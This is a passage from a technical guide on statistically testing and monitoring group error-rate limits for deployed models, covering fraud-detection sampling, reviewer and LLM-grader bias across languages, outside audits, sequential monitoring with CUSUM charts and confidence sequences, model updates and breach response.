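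The two frauds with lower scores account for more than a third of the estimate. If staff had found none of these, the estimated false negative rate would have been 28%, and if they had found five, 49%. This design is hardly better than drawing 252 payments at random from all 3,104, because the bank concentrated too heavily on the doubtful cases. Its estimate of missed frauds would typically be off by about 39, compared with 40 for the random sample.

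The estimate is most precise when the number of reviews in each row is proportional to *N* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*)), where *N* is the number of payments and *p* is the share that are fraudulent. Here that means about 67 reviews near the threshold and 185 among the lower scores, and the typical error falls to about 32. The bank doesn't know *p* in advance, but last month's figures are good enough for planning.

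This method works only if every payment has some chance of selection and the software records that chance when it draws the sample. A review of customer complaints meets neither condition, so it can reveal new problems but can't give an error rate. The exact binomial bound from the previous section doesn't apply to weighted cases. The tester can instead bootstrap by resampling within each row of the table, but the result will be unreliable when a row contains only one or two errors.

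### Reviewers who make mistakes

People who decide whether the model was right also make errors, and they may make more of them for some groups. Records can have the same fault. For example, a program that predicts reoffending is usually trained and tested on records of arrests, which are not the same as offences.

Suppose 1,000 people in one group don't reoffend and the program labels 200 of them high-risk, a false positive rate of 20%. If police wrongly arrest 60 of those 200 and 40 of the other 800, the records will list only 900 people who didn't reoffend, 140 of them labelled high-risk. The measured rate falls to 16%, so the wrongful arrests make the program look better. For the reoffending example in *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) preferred a measure that doesn't use outcomes, because of the history of racial bias in police re-arrests.

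Reviewers should decide before they see the model's answer, or they will tend to agree with it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint test of AI agents by several governments, in which the organisers kept an automatic grader's verdicts out of the human reviewers' sheets for this reason. Mixing in some cases with known answers also helps, because it lets you count the reviewers' errors in each group.

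### Finding out who is in the group

The bank knows how old an account is, but it may not know a customer's ethnicity or whether they have a disability. Sometimes nobody collected this information, or the law restricts its use.

Asking customers gives the most accurate answers about self-described groups, but not everyone replies. Suppose the false positive rate is 4%, and the bank sends its question after customers have used their cards. If half of the customers who weren't wrongly refused reply, but only a quarter of those who were, the rate among people who reply is about 2%. Asking when the account opens avoids this, because the customer hasn't been refused yet. The bank should let people decline and keep the answers away from the staff and software that make decisions. It can also compare how often the model flags people who answered and people who didn't, without knowing anyone's group.

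A trusted third party can hold the group data so that the bank never sees them. For each customer, the bank sends a coded identifier, the model's decision and the outcome. The third party matches the codes to its own records and returns counts of right and wrong decisions for each group. Such counts can be enough to support a finding of discrimination. Zaccour and colleagues describe a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into the tax office's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits. The investigation relied on such counts by gender and served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

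If a group is tiny, its counts may reveal who is in it, so the third party may add random noise. A common method, differential privacy, sets the amount of noise with a number called epsilon, where a smaller epsilon means more noise. With an epsilon of 0.5, noise typically shifts a count by about three. For a group with 12 errors in 400 payments, that changes the error rate by 0.7 percentage points, which may change whether the group meets a 4% limit. With an epsilon of 0.05, the typical shift is 28, which makes the count useless for a group this small.

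The third option is to guess each customer's ethnic group. A program looks up how common their surname is in each group and the ethnic makeup of their neighbourhood, then combines the two into a probability. This needs no new data from customers, but the guesses can make the gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is.

Suppose 1,000 honest customers belong to Group A and 9,000 to Group B. The model wrongly flags 10% of customers in one district and 2% everywhere else, regardless of group. The district contains 600 people from Group A and 400 from Group B. One program guesses customers' groups from their addresses and puts everyone in the district into Group A. Another guesses from names. It also puts 600 people from Group A and 400 from Group B into Group A, but their names are unrelated to where they live.

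| Wrongly flagged | True groups | Guessed from address | Guessed from name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6.8% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Group B | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| **Gap** | 4.4 points | 8.0 points | 2.5 points |

The two programs are equally accurate, but one nearly doubles the measured gap and the other nearly halves it. With a 6% cap, the model would pass on the name-based guesses when it should fail. Counting each person partly in both groups, in proportion to the probability of belonging to each, gives the correct gap of 4.4 points with address-based probabilities but only 1.4 points with name-based ones. This method is correct only if people with the same probability have the same error rate whichever group they belong to.

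Gannamaneni and colleagues tested automatic image tags, which diluted a group's errors just as the name-based guess did. Zaccour and colleagues also cite research by Kallus and others that found guessed groups unreliable for measuring disparities. A bank that has to guess should ask a random sample of customers for their actual group and measure how far the guesses distort each error rate. Without that check, the bank can use guesses to decide where to investigate, but not to show that a group meets its limit.

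### What an outside auditor receives

An auditor depends on whatever data the organisation hands over. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to see how much this matters. They trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health insurance among 221,702 people in New York. They set aside 30% of each dataset for the audit and measured the gap between racial groups. Then they made the audit data worse in various ways and measured the gap again.

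With small samples, the audit could identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. When the true gap was seven percentage points, this happened in over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500.

Missing inputs made audits less reliable when auditors had to run the model themselves. For the insurance model, results became unreliable after the loss of only two or three of its least important inputs. Auditors often don't know the full list of inputs, so they may not notice that any are missing. When 1% of the values for the five main inputs were blank in the disadvantaged group's records, only 72% of results on average stayed within the range of the full audit.

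Synthetic data was the worst substitute. To make it, a program learns the patterns in real records and generates artificial ones. This protects privacy but tends to reduce differences between groups. Zaccour and colleagues created some test cases with very large racial gaps by reassigning people's race in the data. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, showed no gap in these cases, and data from three others understated the gaps.

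Counts with moderate added noise gave reliable results for samples of several thousand, but auditors can't use them to investigate why a group does badly or to define a new group. Auditors who had individual records but no access to the model's decisions had to train a copy of the model, and for the reoffending data they would have needed about 2.6 times as many records.

A company can also change its model after the audit. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which the auditor sees a random half of one group's cases. The company could then change the model's decisions on the other half and shift the group's selection rate by up to 50 percentage points without contradicting its answers to the auditor. The paper proposes choosing which cases to ask about so that any model consistent with the answers must have nearly the same gap in selection rates between groups.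 This requires the auditor to know what family of models the company uses. For a group limit, it is probably simpler to audit the logged decisions that real customers received, along with the model's version number.

### When another model does the grading

A chatbot's groups are often languages or dialects, and there may be millions of answers to check. Many teams have a second language model grade them, a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge". The grader's error rates can differ by language, which can make the chatbot seem to make more errors in one language than another when it doesn't.

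A grader's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it catches, and its specificity is the share of correct answers it does not flag. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers in each of two languages and gets 5% wrong in both.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong answers the grader catches | 450 (90%) | 350 (70%) |
| Good answers it wrongly flags | 190 (2%) | 665 (7%) |
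| All answers it flags | 640 | 1,015 |
| **Reported error rate** | 6.4% | 10.2% |

The reported rate is the true rate × sensitivity, plus (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity). Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

*true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

For Language B this is (0.1015 + 0.93 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.93 − 1), or 5%. For Language A it is 0.044 ÷ 0.88, also 5%.

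To use the formula, someone who knows the language has to check a sample of answers and measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Reusing Language A's figures for Language B would give an error rate of 9.3%, which leaves most of the false gap. If the chatbot's true error rate in Language B were only 3%, the same mistake would give an estimate of 7.8%, and the chatbot would look worse in Language B than in Language A even though it does better there.

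Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. The grader was much better at judging one model's answers than the other's, and applying the same correction to both produced an estimated difference in the wrong direction, with high apparent certainty. The same arithmetic applies when comparing languages. Fiedler shows that the distortion grows as sensitivity + specificity − 1 gets smaller.

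The correction also adds uncertainty, because the grader's sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval that accounts for this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad answers checked by humans, then checking more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. When errors are rare, that usually means checking more good answers, because a small mistake in the specificity affects so many of them.

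A poor grader can save too little human checking to justify using it. The next table shows roughly how many randomly chosen answers people must check to measure a 5% error rate to within one percentage point. It assumes that the grader has marked an unlimited number of other answers.

| Method | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| People only, no grader | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Grader with the correction formula | 1,150 | 7,000 |
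| Human error rate adjusted by the grader | 700 | 1,450 |

In Language B, using the formula takes almost four times as much human work as ignoring the grader. PPI++, in the last row, starts from the error rate people found in their sample and adjusts it according to whether the grader flags a larger share of all answers than of the sample. Fiedler found in simulations that PPI++ performed much better than the formula when the grader was poor. A team using PPI++ needs a separate human-checked sample for each language and each chatbot.

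A reported error rate near zero needs particular caution. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader for AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known error patterns. If a grader catches a fifth of all errors and never flags a good answer, a reported 1% means a true rate of about 5%. If it reports 0%, the true rate could be almost anything until people have checked some answers.

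### How grader accuracy varies by language

Recent measurements show that graders' agreement with human reviewers varies by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government institutes of two models in ten languages. The grader and human reviewers disagreed about 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.3% in French. In four of the languages they disagreed about 5% or fewer. In the most common kind of disagreement, the grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information anyway.

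The later joint test, which covered agents that use software tools, found more disagreement, ranging from 15% to 36% for one grader and from 23% to 41% for another. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. Each model faced only 156 tasks per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

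These disagreement rates can't go into the correction formula, because they mix missed errors with false flags. Some of the disagreement also comes from the reviewers. Vij and colleagues say that most languages had few reviewers and that some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

A lenient grader can hide a failure. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong in a third language, and the grader catches half of those and wrongly flags 1% of the good answers. The reported error rate is 5.9%, lower than the 6.4% reported for Language A, even though Language A's true rate is only 5%.

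In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), eight graders scored professional human translations of the same content in 23 languages. Content in languages with less text on the internet tended to get higher scores. With one cut-off for every language, the share of accepted answers differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. On a set of safety questions, one grader accepted 23% of the answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. It still picked the better of two answers 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a team that tested only this ability would have missed the problem.

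Using a separate cut-off for each language requires the software to recognise the language. When the researchers wrapped Hindi text in English, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the share of accepted answers rose from 50% to 75%.

Graders can also be biased in the opposite direction. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that most graders choosing between an English answer and one in another language prefer the English one, whether or not it is correct. A team therefore has to test its grader on the kind of task it will do in production.

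Some graders do well in many languages. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three graders judged whether chatbots had agreed to write misinformation. They typically matched human reviewers on more than 85% of answers, though they did worse in Igbo. Deciding whether a chatbot refused is fairly easy, however. On other tasks, Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that graders were inconsistent when they judged parallel material in 25 languages. The graders' average agreement score was about 0.3, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

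A model's general ability in a language is a poor predictor of how well it grades in that language. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that the model with the best score on a Korean knowledge test was the worst at judging safety in Korean.

Researchers often skip the necessary checks on LLM graders. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used them. Eight didn't compare the grader with any reference answers, and three of the eight were grading text in languages with little available data. Others checked the grader in only some of their languages. One team built a grader for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, the language least likely to need the check.

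The review adds that human reviewers can also misjudge a dialect they don't know, so a team should record who its reviewers are and which languages and dialects they speak. If the team can't find anyone qualified to check a language, it can't correct the grader's figures for that language, and the verdict on the group limit should be "not shown".

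## Deciding, month after month, whether a limit has been broken

Once outcomes start to arrive, the bank can repeat its test every month on new cases. But a test that seldom gives a false alarm when run once will give many if the bank keeps running it. Suppose the bank checks ten groups a month, the model is exactly at the limit in each, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a breach. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% for a single group (1 − 0.95^12) and 99.8% across all ten (1 − 0.95^120). On average, the bank would get six false alarms a year.

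Repeated testing can also make a bad model look acceptable, as retests before release can. If a group's error rate is just over the limit, a supplier that runs 12 monthly tests has almost a 46% chance of getting at least one "met" result to show its customers.

Testing all the cases collected so far, instead of only the latest month's, slows the build-up of false alarms because the checks then share most of their data. But with ordinary 5% tests, a false alarm is still certain eventually.

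### Planned looks with a shared error budget

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and divide the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among them. Ten groups and 12 months make 120 checks, so each may have at most a 0.042% chance of a false alarm. The chance of any false alarm during the year is then at most 5%, whether or not the checks are independent. The bank could also give larger shares to the groups in which errors do the most harm.

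The shared budget slows detection. For a group with a 2% limit and 200 labelled cases a month, eight errors would count as a breach under an ordinary 5% test, but the shared budget raises the threshold to 13. If the true error rate doubled to 4%, the group would reach 13 errors in only 6% of months, so the bank would take 17 months on average to notice.

Checking less often helps. Quarterly checks would total 40 a year, each with a 0.125% share of the budget and 600 cases. The bank would then need at least 25 errors to conclude that the limit had been broken. A 4% error rate produces that many in about 45% of quarters, so the average delay would fall to about seven months.

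A yearly allowance for false alarms also has to be renewed. If the bank accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, it has up to a 40% chance of at least one in ten years.

### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to notice when a process goes wrong. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small excesses over several months, so it can detect a rise too small to notice in any single month. Here is how it works for the same group.

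1. The bank picks an acceptable error rate and one it wants to detect quickly, here 2% and 4%. In 200 cases these give four and eight errors on average.
2. It picks a reference value between the two, here six errors.
3. Each month it adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts six. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero.
4. The chart gives an alarm when the total reaches a level chosen in advance, here also six.

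Suppose the group has 4, 7, 9, 5 and 10 errors in five successive months. The total is then 0, 1, 4, 3 and 7, and the chart gives an alarm in the fifth month. If the number of cases varies from month to month, the bank can subtract 3% of that month's cases instead of six.

A higher alarm level makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. With a level of six, a group that stays at 2% gets a false alarm about once in 35 years, and a rise to 4% takes 3.6 months on average to detect. A rule based on each month separately would need a threshold of 11 errors in a month to keep false alarms about as rare, and would take 5.6 months on average to detect the same rise.

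If the total were not reset at zero, a long run of good months would push it far below zero, and later errors would have to bring it back up before anyone noticed them.

A CUSUM chart makes false alarms rare, but it doesn't limit the chance of ever having one. Across ten groups, the bank should expect a false alarm about every three and a half years. The chart also doesn't estimate the current error rate. Dolin and colleagues cite research that used CUSUM charts to track changes in the inputs of medical AI systems, but a chart for a group limit has to count errors.

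### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives the bank an interval for the error rate that it can update after every case. In an ordinary series of 95% intervals, each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, but in a 95% confidence sequence, the chance that any interval in the whole series misses is at most 5%. The bank can therefore check as often as it likes and stop once it is clear whether the limit has been broken.

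Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, describe a monitor of this kind for updates to AI agents. They first show why tests before release can't replace such a monitor. They built 272 pairs of simulated deployments. Each pair had a safe version and a harmful version with identical records before release, so any method that used only those records had to give the same answer for both.

Their monitor spreads an error budget α over *G* groups and over every possible number of outcomes *n*. After the *n*th outcome in a group, it spends

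*α ÷ (G × n × (n + 1))*

This never exceeds the budget, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 and so on add up to 1 however long the series continues. The monitor puts each share into Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far a measured rate can stray from the true one. This gives an interval that extends on either side of the measured rate by

*√(ln(2G × n × (n + 1) ÷ α) ÷ (2n))*

With ten groups and α = 5%, that is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 3.5 after 10,000. The monitor approves the update if the upper end is at or below the limit in every group and holds it if the lower end is above the limit in any group. Otherwise it makes no decision yet.

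These intervals are far too wide for low limits. Even if the model made no errors, the monitor would need about 33,500 outcomes to show that a group meets a 2% limit. At 200 outcomes a month, that would take 14 years. The intervals are so wide because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any error rate, including 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample.

Behera and Payal also tried a tighter method, the beta-binomial confidence sequence. It uses the bets described in the section on testing before release, but spreads the stake over many possible error rates instead of choosing one. In a simple version, the interval contains every rate at which the chance of exactly *k* errors in *n* cases is more than α ÷ (*G* × (*n* + 1)). The table shows the intervals for a measured error rate of 2%, again with ten groups.

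| Outcomes in the group | Hoeffding | Beta-binomial | Ordinary 95% interval, one group, one look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% to 12% | 0.6% to 4.6% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 0% to 5.5% | 1.4% to 2.7% | 1.7% to 2.3% |

With the beta-binomial version, it takes 578 outcomes without an error to show that a model meets a 2% limit. If the error rate is a steady 4%, the lower end of the interval rises above 2% after about 1,200 outcomes, or six months.

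In their simulations, Behera and Payal set the limit at 15% and varied how far the true rate was from the limit, how common the rarest group was, and whether all outcomes or only half were available, which gave 18 settings. A method succeeded in a setting if, within 20,000 observations, it was right in at least 80% of runs and approved at most 5% of harmful updates, with a margin for chance. The Hoeffding monitor succeeded in four settings and the beta-binomial version in nine. The Wilson interval, an ordinary confidence interval, succeeded in 12, but it isn't valid when the data are checked repeatedly.

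The Hoeffding monitor made almost no wrong decisions, but after 20,000 observations it still had not reached a decision in about 70% of runs. A group with 2% of the traffic contributes at most 400 of those observations, so the lack of a decision isn't surprising.

A confidence sequence can be nearly as precise as other valid methods. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitored models that predict which homeowners will repay their mortgages early. In simulations with 36 monthly looks, confidence sequences were about as wide as intervals that divided the error budget by 36. The bank would therefore lose little precision by using a confidence sequence, which doesn't require it to fix the number of looks in advance.

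### When the error rate doesn't stay still

The monitor's guarantee assumes that each group has one fixed error rate, that outcomes are independent, and that whether an outcome is missing doesn't depend on whether the model was right. The fixed error rate is the least plausible assumption in production, because the usual reason for monitoring a model is that its error rate may change.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) avoids this assumption by tracking the average error rate since monitoring began. It uses a confidence sequence that stays valid when the rate changes from case to case, provided the cases are independent. The method raises an alarm only when errors increase, so it ignores harmless changes in the data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*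 (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends it to cases without confirmed outcomes. Like PPI++ in the previous section, the extended method corrects a second model's labels with a small set of true ones. This can raise the alarm earlier, but the method still needs some true labels in every period.

An average error rate since the start of monitoring can be valid but slow to detect a rise, because the earlier cases dilute the recent errors. Suppose a group has 200 cases a month and a 2% error rate for two years, and the rate then doubles to 4%. It would take about 15 months for the whole beta-binomial interval to lie above 2%, compared with six if monitoring had begun on the day of the change. After those 15 months, the average since the start would be 2.8%.

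The bank can reduce this problem by dropping old cases. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) tested a confidence sequence on simulated data streams that changed over time. The sequence was designed to miss the true average in at most 5% of streams, but it missed in 6.3% when the change was smooth and 15.6% when it came in sudden bursts. Restarting the sequence on a sliding window of recent cases reduced these figures to 0.01% and 6.5%.

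Xu starts a new confidence sequence every month and keeps the old ones running. If nothing has changed, all of them should contain the same true value, so the method raises an alarm when no value is in all of them. At the 5% level, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. With ten groups, this could mean a false alarm every two months, so each group would need a stricter level. But the guarantee is a worst case, and when Xu simulated 144 months without any change, only 6% to 7% of runs had a false alarm.

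### How long a rise goes unnoticed

A longer window gives the bank more cases, so it can detect smaller rises, but it has to wait longer for each answer. The table shows the average delay for a group with 200 labelled cases a month and an error rate of 2% before the rise. The bank checks at the end of each window, and the rise begins at the start of one.

| Rule | Gives an alarm at | Rise to 3% | Rise to 4% | Rise to 8% |
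|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month window | 11 errors in 200 | 25 months | 5.6 months | 1.1 months |
| Three-month window | 22 errors in 600 | 15 months | 4.3 months | 3 months |
| Six-month window | 36 errors in 1,200 | 11 months | 6.2 months | 6 months |
| One-year window | 62 errors in 2,400 | 13 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| CUSUM chart | A running total of 6 | 12 months | 3.6 months | 1.1 months |

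Under every rule, a group that stays at 2% gets a false alarm about once in 33 to 45 years, so the comparison is fair. The one-month window detects sudden large failures well but small rises poorly, and the one-year window is too slow for anything serious. The CUSUM chart does well in every column because it has no fixed window. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves that the delay of a related method is also shorter when the rise is larger.

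Late labels add to these delays. If the bank waits 60 days for fraud reports, it will notice a doubled error rate after five or six months on average. Labelling more cases is the most direct way to shorten this time. With 200 labelled cases a week, the bank could update the same CUSUM chart weekly and detect the rise in about four weeks, plus the 60-day wait for reports. Each group would then have a false alarm about every eight years.

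The bank can treat an alarm as a reason to test again rather than as a breach. It would draw a fresh random sample and run a single exact test, as it did before release. It needs new cases because the ones that set off the alarm will show a high error rate even if the alarm was false. With 600 new cases and a 2% limit, the test would confirm a breach about 88% of the time if the true rate were 4%. A group at exactly 2% that set off an alarm would fail the second test less than 5% of the time, so even with ten groups a false breach would be very rare.

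This arrangement lets the bank set a sensitive alarm, since a false alarm leads only to some extra labelling. The requirement should specify both steps and a deadline for the second, or an alarm could stay unconfirmed for months.

### Testing for decline and testing against the limit

Few organisations monitor in any of these ways. Dolin and colleagues, who argue that statistically valid monitoring should be standard in digital health, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release. They describe current practice as manual and sporadic, so patients may suffer considerable harm before a clinician notices that a model has got worse.

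They distinguish their test for decline since release, described earlier, from a specification test, which compares current performance with a fixed minimum. The two tests can disagree, as in this hypothetical example, where the error limit is 4% and error may rise by at most one percentage point since release.

| Error rate at release | Error rate now | Test for decline | Test against the limit |
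|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | Alarm | No alarm |
| 3.8% | 4.3% | No alarm | Alarm |

A group limit calls for a specification test, because the current error rate affects the people in the group, whatever the rate used to be. A test for decline is a useful early warning, since a rate that has tripled probably has a cause worth finding before the rate passes the limit. But a test for decline can't replace the specification test, and it has to allow for uncertainty in both the old and new error rates.

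Both tests use cases from one fixed period after release. A hospital that repeated either test every month would have the same false-alarm problem as the bank and would need one of the remedies above. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method works for either purpose and allows continuous checking. For gap caps, *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) offers a sequential test of whether two groups are treated differently and explains how to handle changes in the model or the population.

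### When the model itself changes

Updating a model makes the old evidence less relevant. If the bank adds the new model's results to two years of results from the old one, it has the dilution problem again. If it starts from zero after each update and updates every month, no version will have more than 200 labelled cases in a small group, and the bank will almost never be able to show that a version meets or breaks a limit.

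The bank can often keep some of the old evidence by running both models on the same recent payments. When the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the payments they disagree on can change the error rate. Suppose the bank has shown that the old model wrongly flags at most 3.2% of honest payments by older customers. If the two models disagree on at most 0.5% of those payments, the new one wrongly flags at most 3.7%, still within the 4% limit. This comparison needs no new labels, but it assumes that the group's payments haven't changed since the bank collected the old evidence.

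The argument is much weaker for missed frauds, because only about 10% of payments from new accounts are fraudulent. If the models disagree on 0.5% of all payments from new accounts, and all of those payments are fraudulent, the false negative rate could change by five percentage points.

When the models disagree too often for this shortcut, the bank can label only the disagreements. Suppose it tests both models on the same 2,000 honest payments and they disagree on 60. The new model is wrong on 40 of these and the old one on 20, so the false positive rate has risen by 20 ÷ 2,000, or one percentage point. The standard error of that difference is about 0.4 points. If the rates are about 4% and 5%, testing each model on a separate sample of 2,000 would have given a standard error of about 0.65 points. Separate samples would need nearly three times as many cases to match the precision of the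 paired test, and staff would have to label far more of them.

Balachandran combined these ideas with a confidence sequence and tested them on 785 pairs of old and new models. The method approved 56% of harmless updates without labels. When it needed labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling every case. The type of update predicted the harm poorly. Storing a model's numbers with less precision hardly affected accuracy, but another change meant to make models cheaper to run reduced it by a median of 14 percentage points.

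The method can test each group separately if the groups share the error budget. It can also spread one budget over an unlimited series of updates by giving the *k*th update a share proportional to 1/*k*². If the total is 5%, the first update gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%.

This limits false verdicts, but a group's error rate can still rise over a series of correct ones. If each update is allowed to raise the rate by up to half a percentage point, six updates could take it from 2% to 5% without any of them failing. The bank should therefore also check each new version against the group limit itself.

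### Auditing a series of updates

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied how to audit an organisation's claim that its updates have narrowed the gap between two groups. In each of ten periods, the auditor runs the updated model and the original on the same fresh, labelled cases. The auditor subtracts the original model's gap from the updated model's and averages the differences over the ten periods. A result counts as a reduction or an increase only if the whole confidence interval lies more than half a percentage point from zero.

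They simulated 2,000 such audits of true positive rates, with 1,250 cases per period, and calculated the intervals from the same data in two common ways. The two methods gave intervals of the same width but placed them differently around the estimate.

| | Percentile bootstrap | Basic bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change (should be 95%) | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 |
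| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 |
| No verdict | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic bootstrap gave more verdicts than the other method, but 10% of them were wrong, compared with 4% for the other method. Thirteen of the wrong verdicts declared a reduction that had not happened. In other settings the basic bootstrap had better coverage, so it is better to choose and check the method before the audit.

Part of the difficulty is that small gaps tend to look larger than they are when they are measured without regard to direction. Even if two groups have the same true rate, chance will make their measured rates differ, and the size of that difference can't be negative. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the original model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of five percentage points. With 500 and 2,000 relevant cases in the two groups, the audit would show an increase of only about three points on average,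 because it overstates the original model's gap. Averaging over more periods makes the result more precise but doesn't remove this bias. An absolute cap on each group's error rate doesn't have this problem.

A real reduction in the gap can also occur while a group's error rate rises. Ceross and Zhu used census records to compare employment predictions for Black and White people. When every record counted equally, updating reduced the gap in false positive rates by 0.7 percentage points, but the false positive rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When they weighted the records by the number of people each represented, the gap grew by 0.5 points instead.

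They recommend that an audit report cover five things: the comparison and the population it concerns; how the auditor obtained the cases and labels; how the auditor calculated the uncertainty; the margin, fixed before anyone sees the results; and each group's rates under both models, which would have exposed the census result.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, instead ask which updates a company could make without changing the property an auditor has measured. The company tells the auditor what kinds of model it might switch to. The auditor then uses a sample of the current model's decisions to estimate the gap in selection rates and to pick out the candidate models that would have about the same gap. This approach leaves much more room for useful updates than Yan and Zhang's earlier method, which kept the model almost unchanged after an audit.

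Ajarra and Basu prove that the number of decisions the auditor needs grows with the variety of ways the candidate models can treat the two groups. If that variety is unlimited, no sample is large enough. They tested the method on the COMPAS data and on records of school students, using a simple model that its owner might replace with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points for COMPAS and 0.8 for the students. Errors of this size may be too large for checking a tight cap on the gap. The experiments also measured selection rates, which can stay the same while error rates change. A bank can check error rates more directly if it can run the new model on labelled cases before switching.

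### Whether the model, the cases or the labels changed

A group's error rate can rise even when the model hasn't changed, because the mix of cases within the group is different or the people who decide the right answers are working differently.

A group's false positive rate can rise from 2% to 4% because its members make more of their payments online, even if the model's error rates for shop and online payments stay the same. Suppose the model wrongly flags 1% of the group's honest payments in shops and 6% of those online. When 20% of the group's honest payments are online, its overall rate is 2%. When that share rises to 60%, the overall rate is 4%.

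A change in labelling could produce the same rise. Suppose the model used to flag 200 of 10,000 honest payments, or 2%. The bank then starts labelling a purchase as honest even if the customer later disputes it with the shop, which moves 210 flagged payments from "fraud" to "honest". The false positive rate becomes 410 ÷ 10,210, or 4%, though the model's decisions have not changed.

The bank can separate these causes if it has kept old cases, the model's answers to them and the original labels.

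| Possible cause | What to do | What points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Run the current software on the old cases | Its answers differ from the logged ones |
| The mix of cases | Compare error rates within each type of case, before and after | The rates are steady but the shares have moved |
| The labels | Have staff label a sample of old cases again by the current procedure, without seeing the original labels | The new labels differ from the old ones |

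Checking the model first makes sense because the test is quick and needs no staff time. The test can also reveal an unannounced change, such as a supplier replacing the model behind an online service. The log of updates may help too. For example, one of the alarms in Xu's study came in January 2005, when the mortgage model had its first yearly retraining after monitoring began.

If all three checks find nothing, the relationship between the inputs and the outcomes may have changed. For example, criminals may have learned to make their payments look legitimate. Monitors that track only the inputs can't detect this kind of change.

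Xu's study shows how to separate such a change from a change in the number of events. When interest rates fall, many more homeowners repay early, and a model's predictions will be too low even if it still ranks the homeowners correctly. Xu therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and asks only whether they came from the homeowners with the higher scores. The model's ranking accuracy varied a good deal from month to month, but chance and changes in the mix of loans would have produced 70% to 78% of that variation even if the relationship between scores and repayments had stayed the same. A team that reacted to every dip would mostly have been responding to those two causes.

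The right repair depends on the cause of the breach, but the cause doesn't always excuse it. If customers have moved online, the model now wrongly flags 4% of the group's honest payments, and the limit is broken even though the model hasn't changed. If only the labelling rule has changed, the bank should recalculate the old rate under the new rule before deciding. The recalculation may show that the group was over its limit all along.

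## What to do when a group's limit is broken

Once a second test has confirmed a breach, every day of delay means more errors for the group. Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments a day, its model wrongly flags 18% of honest payments from new accounts, as in the first section, and the bank refuses every flagged payment automatically. It then wrongly refuses 324 payments a day from these customers, or almost 2,300 during a week of meetings about what to do. The bank should therefore agree on its response in advance and write it into the requirement.

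### The order of response

1. Someone outside the model team recalculates the error rate from the raw log. This person checks the rule for membership, the denominator, the labels and the model's version number. Two days should be enough, because the aim is to catch a clerical mistake, not to give the model another chance to pass.
2. The bank contains the harm, for example by having staff decide the group's cases. It also looks for customers whom the model has already harmed and unblocks their cards.
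3. The team finds the cause, using the checks of the model, the cases and the labels from the previous section.
4. The team repairs the fault.
5. The team retests every group for both kinds of error, on cases that nobody used in the repair.

If the errors do serious harm and containment is easy to undo, the bank should swap the first two steps, starting containment at the first alarm and ending it if the alarm turns out to be false.

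### What each response costs, and whom

| Response | How soon it helps | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide the group's cases | Days | The bank, and customers who wait | Staff may simply agree with the model |
| Suspend the model | Hours | Everyone the model was helping | The fallback may be worse |
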